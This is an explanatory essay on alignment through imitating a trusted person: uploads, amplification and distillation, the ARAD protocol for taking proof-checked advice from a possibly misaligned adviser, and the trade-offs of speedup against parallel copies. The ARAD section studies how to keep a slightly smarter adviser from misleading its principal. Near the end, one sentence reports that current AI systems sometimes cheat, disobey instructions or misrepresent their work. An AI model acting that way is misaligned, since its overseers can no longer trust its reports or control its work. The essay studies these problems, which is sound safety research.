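| Strong necessity | No system except an upload can share her aims perfectly | A very strong claim, but reasonably plausible |

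His argument for sufficiency rests mostly on how people would feel. He wouldn't exploit his own upload, and he doesn't think it would turn on him. He expects that an upload of a typical person would protect the original if it gained enormous power. He adds that torture could probably turn almost any upload against the original.

To argue for necessity, he considers a system that learns what a person wants by watching her. To serve her across many different tasks, the system would have to keep consulting an ever more detailed model of her, which he expects would eventually become a full upload. He considers altruists, parents and close friends as possible counterexamples, since they all care about people they aren't copies of. He answers that their aims only imperfectly match those of the people they care about, and that friends are close partly because each can simulate the other in some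 detail.

If Wyeth is right about necessity, distillation is risky even if the student gets few answers wrong, because training rewards it for giving the team's answers, not for keeping whatever produced them. A student that learns only to prove theorems gains little from a model of what Hana cares about outside mathematics, so it may not keep one. By Wyeth's reasoning, the engineers would have to train each student on a wide range of situations in which her concerns affect the answer, even if they only want it to do mathematics.

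Wei Dai, who writes on the philosophy of AI safety, argued that the necessity claim depends on an unsettled question in metaethics, the study of what values are. People's wishes are vague, and there may be facts about the right way to turn them into definite preferences. If so, a system that learned those facts could apply them to Hana without running a copy of her. A copy might even be the wrong choice, since it could lack the ability or interest to discover them. If there are no such facts, running her mind may be the only way to find out what she would want.

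Wyeth takes the second view. He thinks that a person's values may be about as complex as her whole mind, so that evaluating them exactly means running it. Dai asked whether anyone should base a safety plan on a position that philosophers are unlikely to settle in time. Wyeth answered that his plan doesn't depend on that position, because if some uploads can work out their own values, or build a system that can, they will have time to do so once the immediate danger from AI has passed.

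They also disagree about the risk of copying people accurately. Dai fears that people with the resources of entire stars might do something terrible with them or just waste them. Wyeth would choose the first people carefully and rely on laws after that, and he is less worried about losing, say, 10% or 20% of what the future could hold. Dai replied that people chosen for their skill in philosophy would not be representative. They would include far more atheists, for example. His objection applies to Hana even if every round is perfect. The engineers chose her for her mathematics, and a faithful copy would keep any faults that she has never had the power to act on.

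### Taking advice from a slightly smarter system

In 2025, Wyeth and Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, proposed a different way to improve a trusted agent without changing its aims. They call it Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation, or ARAD. Copies of the agent don't have to supply the extra ability, as they do in IDA. Developers build a separate adviser that is slightly smarter than the agent and strictly limit how it can help:

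1. The process starts with someone whose aims the developers endorse, called the principal. For Hana's engineers, this would be Hana.
2. The developers train an adviser that is only slightly smarter than she is.
3. She consults it under a fixed set of rules, called a protocol, that should make following the advice harmless on average.
4. The developers record what the pair does and train a student to imitate it.
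5. The student becomes the principal in the next round, with a smarter adviser.

The adviser might not share Hana's aims, so the protocol has to protect her even from advice chosen to mislead her. In the strictest version, she names a statement and the adviser may only try to prove or disprove it. A program checks the proof, and she learns the result without reading the proof herself. She would relax these limits only when she had good reason to think it was safe.

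Wyeth and Demski illustrate the idea with a gamble. Hana can take a sure 6 dollars, or draw one of ten equally likely numbers, which pays either 10 dollars or nothing. Whether a number pays depends on a digit she could find only by undoing a scramble, which takes far more computation than she has. If each number is as likely to pay as not, the gamble is worth 5 dollars on average, so she should take the 6.

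Now suppose the adviser unscrambles seven of the numbers and proves that all seven pay. Even if the other three pay nothing, the gamble is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 dollars, so she should take it. If the adviser proves only that five pay, the gamble could be worth as little as 5 dollars, and she should refuse. The adviser may have left out the other five because they pay nothing, so she can't assume they have even odds.

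Refusing can be expensive, so it helps to know what the adviser can't do. Suppose that the five unproved numbers use a much harder scramble, and Hana has good reason to believe that the adviser can't undo it either. Then it can't have left those numbers out because of what they pay, and she can treat them as even chances:

| What the adviser has proved | What Hana assumes about the other draws | Value of the gamble | Her choice |
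|---|---|---|---|
| Seven draws pay | They pay nothing | $7.00 | Gamble |
| Five draws pay | They pay nothing | $5.00 | Take the $6 |
| Five draws pay, and it can't unscramble the rest | Half of them pay | $7.50 | Gamble |

In the last case, proof that three draws pay would be enough, since 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5. If she has to assume the worst, which Wyeth and Demski call "cryptographic pessimism", she needs proof that seven do. They hope to find mathematical rules for when an agent needs this assumption and when it can safely relax it, and to extend those rules to advice that isn't a formal proof.

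One commenter on the plan doubted that anyone could guarantee harmless advice, because "harm" depends on human values, which are too complex to write down. Wyeth replied that the proof should work whatever the principal values, so nobody has to write her values down. Byrnes pointed out that the advisers come from a training method that could produce arbitrarily smart systems, and that developers only choose to use it a little at a time, so they must judge accurately how smart each adviser is. He thinks this is hard for a system that keeps learning, because nobody can know how good it will be at a subject until it has studied it. Wyeth put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 25% even if developers did everything right, though he thought the failure would probably happen near human level and might be recoverable.

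Wyeth later added a note to the proposal saying he doubts it is a workable plan. One problem he gives is that limits on the adviser's computing time don't cover what it worked out during training (amortisation). Hana can relax her pessimism only if she knows what the adviser can't compute. If it might already have worked out how to undo the harder scramble, she has to assume the worst again and refuse the gamble with five proved draws.

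He still thinks ARAD is useful as a simpler version of the alignment problem for theorists to work on. His later proposal, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, omits the adviser.

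## Does the pipeline beat running the imitation faster?

At a hundred times human speed, Hana's sideload would do a century of thinking in one year. The engineers wouldn't have to train any students, so they would introduce no copying errors beyond those in the first imitation. They would also know what they were running, because it would be the same model they had tested against Hana.

After he and Wyeth had agreed on what a good imitation would involve, Byrnes asked whether engineers who had found an algorithm that thinks and learns like one particular adult wouldn't already be finished. They could run a million copies at 100 times human speed and have them work together on reducing the danger from AI, through alignment research or in some other way. He thought this was much simpler than Wyeth's rounds and at least as likely to work.

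The computing power required is more plausible than it sounds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading AI company's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's. But Byrnes's million copies at 100 times human speed are equivalent to 100 million people. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, assume that a future AI researcher working at human speed would need a fifth of an H100, a chip for training and running AI models. At that rate, Byrnes's copies would need 20 million chips, twice as many as the large future AI company in their example has. Ten thousand copies at the same speed would need 200,000 chips.

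Training a model usually takes much more computation than running it, so Kosoy expects that whoever trains the first human-level imitations will probably be able to run them well above human speed.

Byrnes's plan uses amplification as well as speedup, because a million copies that work together have to divide the problem, share what they learn and combine their results. The plan leaves out distillation, and therefore the repeated rounds of amplifying and distilling.

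### One amplification instead of ten

Another critic of iterated amplification argued that a single, very large amplification would be enough. To imitate people in many situations, an AI needs a general model of them. An AI that makes films has to predict what will confuse viewers and which endings they would consider happy. An AI that plans people's work has to account for their dislike of being bored, embarrassed or pressured. Once engineers have such a model, the critic said, they can put many imitated people together and let them work for as long as they like. The critic expected this group to solve nearly everything that repeated rounds could.

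The single large team is more reliable because it avoids repeated distillation. If each copying step keeps 95% of what the engineers valued in Hana, the first sideload and every member of the team have 95% of it. After ten further rounds of distillation, the last student has about 57%.

The drawback is that the whole team has to work on every question. The critic hoped that 100 or 1,000 imitated researchers would be enough, since a few people often do much of the important work in a field. If that weren't enough, engineers could train a second system to approximate what the team would produce. This system might predict a group's conclusions without running each researcher, and skip anyone with nothing to contribute, just as a program that calculates gravity can treat a distant cluster of stars as one mass and ignore small, faraway objects.

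A system that learns to reproduce a team's answers with less computation is a distilled student. Training only one such student avoids compounding errors over ten rounds, but that student has to learn to reproduce the entire team at once, and some targets can be learned only in stages.

The critic's opponents replied that nobody has faithful imitations to put in the team. Realistic ones would be rough copies that behave sensibly only in familiar situations and for a short time, and much of the design of iterated amplification is meant to make such copies useful. One commenter added that the starting point might matter less after repeated rounds, if each round moved the model toward the same good end state. In chess, winning games defines that end state. For general reasoning, thinking longer and conferring with others might serve a similar purpose, but nobody has a measure of success as clear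 as a won game. Repeated rounds can also make a model worse, as happened to the one that collapsed in the majority-vote experiments.

For a single conjecture, distillation may not even save compute. Suppose that one copy's answer takes 1 unit of compute, the team's takes 21, and the student needs 10,000 of the team's answers as training data. Producing those answers takes 210,000 units. The student then saves 20 units per question, so it must answer 10,500 questions to make up for this, even if the training run itself takes no compute. For one conjecture, the engineers would do better to run the team once. Deep trees are different because the six-level tree makes more than a million calls to answer one question, so a student that can handle some of those calls soon saves more compute than it took to train.

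### Wyeth's objections to speedup

Wyeth replied to Byrnes that it may be hard to imitate a human faithfully for a thousand years. At 100 times human speed, that would take ten calendar years. No human has lived that long, so the recordings can't show what a thousand-year-old Hana would do, and it isn't clear that there is a right answer for the copy to match. The copy could become unfaithful much earlier, since it would run for longer than Hana's recorded year in less than four days and longer than a forty-year career in under five months.

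*Alignment as uploading with more steps* applies the same worry to uploads. Wyeth expects an emulation's state of mind to drift from the original person's unless someone takes steps to prevent it. The emulation would have to keep studying her just to keep understanding her goals. He suspects that near-perfect agreement would usually decay into caring about her to some degree, or into something worse. As an example of breaking the agreement completely, he imagines running an upload 10,000 times faster than its surroundings until it goes insane.

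Kosoy gives a statistical reason to expect trouble with long runs. If the recordings miss some of what affects Hana, the learner needs enough examples for these influences to average out, and it needs more data to imitate longer stretches of coherent thought. A year of recordings contains 365 examples of how Hana gets through a day, but only 12 of how she gets through a month and one of how she gets through a year. Sideloads might therefore automate many jobs that need only short stretches of thought, but remain unable to do research.

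The engineers could limit drift by stopping each copy after a month of its own time, about seven hours of real time at this speed, and starting a fresh copy from a saved state with the old copy's notes. But the work would then depend on whether the notes can teach new concepts to each fresh copy, which is also the weak point of HCH.

The objection also applies to the loop. Its calls can be short, which protects them from the drift of a copy that has run for centuries. But no human has been in the position of a copy in a huge team, and any change in judgement that affects the team's answers is trained into the next student's weights.

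Wyeth also told Byrnes that running imitations for short times on many problems in parallel would be powerful, but probably much less capable than easier kinds of AI. This gap is the alignment tax, the capability that developers give up for a safer method. Wyeth writes in his essay that a working emulation could run faster as compute grows, making a modest, safe superintelligence possible. But he is almost certain that this scales worse than the usual method of training a huge model on text and then with rewards.

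If the tax were a constant factor, trust might make up for it. For example, if a rival's method always made ten times better use of compute, people who trusted their own emulations more than a company's chatbot might give the emulations ten times as much compute. But if the gap doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in a decade. Wyeth guesses that the tax is more than a constant factor, because human brains are inefficient and can't quickly redesign themselves. In an older discussion of human imitations, a commenter noted that rivals could also use less compute to build profitable systems for jobs that don't require modelling people, then spend the profits on more compute.

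This objection applies at least as strongly to amplification, which in HCH consists of such short parallel runs. A tree with a million calls incurs the overhead a million times for one answer. Distillation can reduce the overhead, but only as far as the student can compress the team's work.

His remaining objection is that running a mind faster doesn't make it a better mind, and that at some point he wants a plan for getting qualitatively past human level. This is his only answer that favours the loop, and it does so less than it seems to. As Christiano accepts, amplification can't outdo unlimited thinking time. A fast enough copy of Hana will reach any insight that is a chain of steps she can take, and dividing the work among copies of her won't reach the insights that aren't. Unless tools or an outside check add something she lacks, the loop has the same limit as unlimited speedup, and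 any advantage would have to come from getting there sooner or with less computation.

Wyeth's own plan is to speed up the emulation first and improve its reasoning later. This works best if rivals pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research. If they don't, the emulation has to start improving itself early, which he thinks is very hard. He considers some changes safe, such as letting the emulation write software tools that work for reasons it understands, but expects tools alone won't reduce the tax much.

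### Waiting for experiments

Hana's conjecture is about neural networks, so she may need to train some to test her guesses. Suppose that she would spend 30% of the year waiting for these experiments and the rest thinking. A copy that thinks *k* times faster shortens only the thinking. If *w* is the share of time spent waiting, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ( *w* + (1 − *w*)/*k* ).

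With *w* = 0.3 and *k* = 100, this is 1/0.307, or about 3.3. The thinking shrinks from 256 days to under three, but the copy still waits 110 days for results. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl used the same formula for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. A small amount of waiting is enough to waste most of the speed:

| Share of project spent waiting | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 100× faster | Thinking 1,000× faster |
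|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 19.6× |
| 30% | 2.7× | 3.3× | 3.3× |

A distilled student would save less than three days by thinking even faster, so it could help more by choosing better experiments. If it needed only half as many, it would wait 55 days and finish the project 6.4 times faster than Hana.

But a fast copy can get some of that quality by thinking more. Suppose the copy can halve the number of experiments only by thinking ten times as much as Hana would about which ones to run. Its thinking then takes 26 days, and the project still goes 4.5 times faster. The engineers would need the loop only for improvements in judgement that more thinking by the same copy can't provide.

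According to Chan and colleagues, training a frontier model can currently take three months or more, and nobody has direct evidence of how much such delays would slow automated AI research. If the conjecture could be tested only on a new frontier model, the engineers would have to wait months for the result, however fast the copy thought. Developers might avoid some of these delays by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by finding ways to train more efficiently.

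### Faster researchers or more of them?

Engineers with a fixed number of chips can run one copy at high speed or many copies more slowly. 100 copies at human speed and one copy at 100 times human speed do the same amount of thinking per day. The fast copy can also do work whose steps must happen in order, which the 100 copies can't divide among themselves.

Suppose half of Hana's thinking consists of ideas that each depend on the one before, and the copies can split the rest perfectly. With the same 110 days of waiting, a hundred copies at human speed would finish in 239 days, 1.5 times faster than Hana. One fast copy would finish 3.3 times faster than Hana.

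*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a simple model of this kind of limit. In the model, a task is a series of decisions, and AI agents need a person's judgement to make the novel ones. If that judgement takes up a tenth of the work, adding agents can't make the whole task more than ten times faster. The result follows largely from the assumptions, as Liang acknowledges, but it makes a good case for fast sideloads, because the bottleneck is a living person, whom nobody can speed up. A copy of Hana could do this part of the work at 100 times her speed, provided that its judgement was as good as hers.

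Many models of research use an exponent λ to represent the loss from dividing work, so that N equally fast researchers achieve as much as one researcher who is N^λ times faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes such a penalty, with λ at most 1. With λ = 0.7, a hundred copies achieve as much as one copy running 25 times faster, and with λ = 0.3, as much as one running four times faster. For any λ below 1, the engineers gain more from running one copy N times faster than from running N copies, as long as the chips can run it that fast and it doesn't have to wait for anything else.

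Greenblatt and Lifland tried to estimate what speed, numbers and talent would add together. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like a rapidly expanded AI company's | Like the world's 100 best |
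| H100 chips per person | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers run 50 times faster than people, so they experience one calendar year as 50. The argument is that if SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp, then AutomatedCorp should achieve much more. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress, and that AutomatedCorp would advance AI algorithms about 20 times faster than NormalCorp.

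The estimate discounts parallel work with an exponent of about 0.3 as the staff grows from 4,000 to 200,000. At that exponent, having 50 times as many researchers speeds up the work about 3.2 times, far less than the 50 times from running each researcher faster. Together these would give a speedup of 160 times, before counting any improvement in quality, but the estimate for the whole company is only 20. Most of the difference must come from compute, since each fast researcher has one chip for experiments, while a NormalCorp employee has 2,500.

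The figure of 20 is a guess, and several commenters doubted the comparison behind it. One pointed out that ordinary large training runs take longer than SlowCorp's week, so the company would struggle in a field built around much slower schedules. If AI research had always worked under those constraints, it would have developed methods to suit them, and nobody knows how fast such a field would move. Another thought that progress depends on experiments near the size of the largest models, because ideas that help small models can fail in large ones or even make them worse. A company with plenty of thinkers and few chips would then be stuck. The reply was that it could aim for smaller models, giving up a little over four years of algorithmic progress to be able to experiment at full scale.

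There is little evidence on the dispute. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also predicts that limited compute and months-long training runs will slow progress, although AI progress still accelerates in its model.

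Even a fixed exponent may overstate the benefit of large teams, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers always raises the rate of progress by the same percentage. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers a project can use. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Better "parallelization technology", meaning tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining work, raises the limit. If these tools don't improve quickly enough, adding researchers may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

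Byrnes's million copies would run into this limit. They would have some advantages over human staff at the start, because they could share code and experiment logs and wouldn't need years of training. But Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr, and a million Hanas would have the same problem to a greater degree. Amplification's methods for dividing work and sharing memory are parallelization technology, so developing them would make both Byrnes's plan and the loop more useful.

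Trammell says researchers have barely studied how large the effect is. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Hana's engineers could run this test and compare each group with a single faster copy that uses the same computing power.

For a team of 21, the options compare roughly as follows:

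| Method | Serial time | Total computation | Faithfulness | Ceiling without outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at 100× speed | A year of thought takes 3.7 days | The same as at human speed | One copying step, then possible drift in long runs | What Hana could work out with unlimited time |
| 21 separate copies | As long as for one copy | 21 times one copy's | One copying step, and runs can stay short | Her best attempt, if someone can recognise it |
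| One amplification | Shorter where the parts can run at once | 21 times one copy's | One copying step, but in a team unlike any in her recordings | What Hana could work out with unlimited time |
| The full loop | One student's run per question, after a training run in each round | About one copy's per question, plus the team's answers for training | Another copying step in every round | The same, or less if the student can't match the team |

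The engineers can combine the pipeline with faster running. A team of fast copies gains from both speed and dividing the work, and so would a fast distilled student. The engineers could also ask the copies to make their own software more efficient, so that they run faster on the same chips. A software change that leaves every prediction the same keeps the imitation just as faithful, but training a smaller model to behave almost the same way is another distillation.

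### The imitation plateau

Around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, Kosoy described the imitation plateau. In her scenario, AI systems reach roughly human level by imitating people, automate a lot of work, and then improve little for some time.

She thinks this possible because imitating a mind may be easier than learning to act well in the world. Learning theorists call a target realisable if one of the hypotheses the learner can consider matches it exactly. With enough computing power, the learner could consider a program that matches Hana, but not one that matches the whole world, which contains Hana and everyone else. An algorithm that works only on realisable targets would fail if it tried to learn directly how to act in the world, but it could learn to imitate Hana, whose way of thinking does work there. Its developers would then have a human-level system without knowing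 how to build general intelligence.

Such a system could still beat people if its developers ran it faster, removed some of the random variation in its behaviour, or always started it in a favourable state, as if Hana were having one of her good days. The chess networks that outplayed the people they imitated did so by removing random variation.

A commenter objected that sideloads at this level would be good enough to amplify and distil, which should take them past human level soon afterwards. Kosoy answered that the amplified system could be too complex to distil. The developers could give the learning algorithm more compute until it could learn the system, but she didn't think this would be better than using the compute to run the sideloads faster.

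The commenter replied that the main obstacle was the data. People publish their conclusions but leave out most of the slow thinking that led to them, so a model has to guess at it. Sideloads could write down the missing thinking for the next model to learn from. The commenter argued that any algorithm can be written as a sequence of thoughts, so a model could learn the right habits if they were in the data.

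Kosoy saw no strong reason why this would lead to superintelligence. Writing out Hana's way of thinking doesn't improve it, and a completely different algorithm might get much further with the same compute. An imitator also can't distinguish the features of the text that matter for reaching the goal from those that are just one of several ways to phrase an idea, so it has to learn both. That may be much harder than reaching the goal.

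The experiments described earlier mostly support her on this point, since the clearest lasting gains came from loops with an outside check, which supplies the missing information about what matters. An amplified sideload with a proof checker therefore has a better chance of getting past the plateau than one without, at least on problems that someone can state formally. Training on the checker's verdicts would also mean the system was no longer a pure imitation.

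The plateau could end without successful distillation. Fast sideloads could do AI research until they found the ingredients that imitation had missed. The commenter thought the plateau would last only if nobody could run sideloads faster than people and the amplified ones stayed less effective than very clever humans. Kosoy agreed that the plateau might be short and that spare computing power would matter most, but she thought sideloads might still need years to find the missing ingredients. Developers might also have enough data to imitate an average person long before they could imitate a good AI researcher, since there are far fewer researchers to record.

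This way out is a problem for the engineers if they want to preserve Hana's aims. The sideloads would escape the limits of imitation by inventing a successor that doesn't imitate her, and they would have to solve the alignment problem for it. Running faster would give them more time to do that, but it wouldn't give them a copy of Hana's values to put into the new system.

### What the systems of 2026 can test

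Frontier AI shows no sign of having reached such a plateau. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, while those of 2023 could manage tasks lasting seconds. According to Anthropic's own figures, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. They carried out 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August.

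In some tests, the systems have found better solutions than experts to a problem in AI safety research and, in some situations, predicted more accurately which research ideas would work. An automated pipeline wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But the systems sometimes cheat, disobey instructions or misrepresent their work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days, and systems that score well on benchmarks don't always make companies more productive.

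None of this tests pure imitation, because these systems don't learn only by imitating. Developers first train them to predict human text, but the recent progress in mathematics and coding that Chan and colleagues describe comes from letting models make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. The systems in Kosoy's scenario lack something general intelligence needs, and reward from checkable tasks may supply part of it. Sideloads that don't learn from reward could therefore plateau even if systems that do learn from it improve quickly.

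The record does make a long plateau for the whole industry less likely, because developers have already found a way to improve on imitation where they can check the results. It also gives some support to Wyeth's fear of a growing alignment tax. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current pace, and note that people may be unable to demonstrate tasks that are beyond them. Systems that learn from their own successes can keep improving in fields with fast, reliable feedback, while Hana's engineers could still train only on what Hana and her copies produced.

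To test the plateau itself, researchers would have to train a large model only to imitate people, let it think faster and longer without any reward, and see whether it levels off near the best of the people it learned from. They could then run rounds of amplification and distillation on that model, and let an unchanged copy use the same total compute to run faster. If the amplified and distilled model solved problems that the faster copy could not, the loop would have done more than save time.
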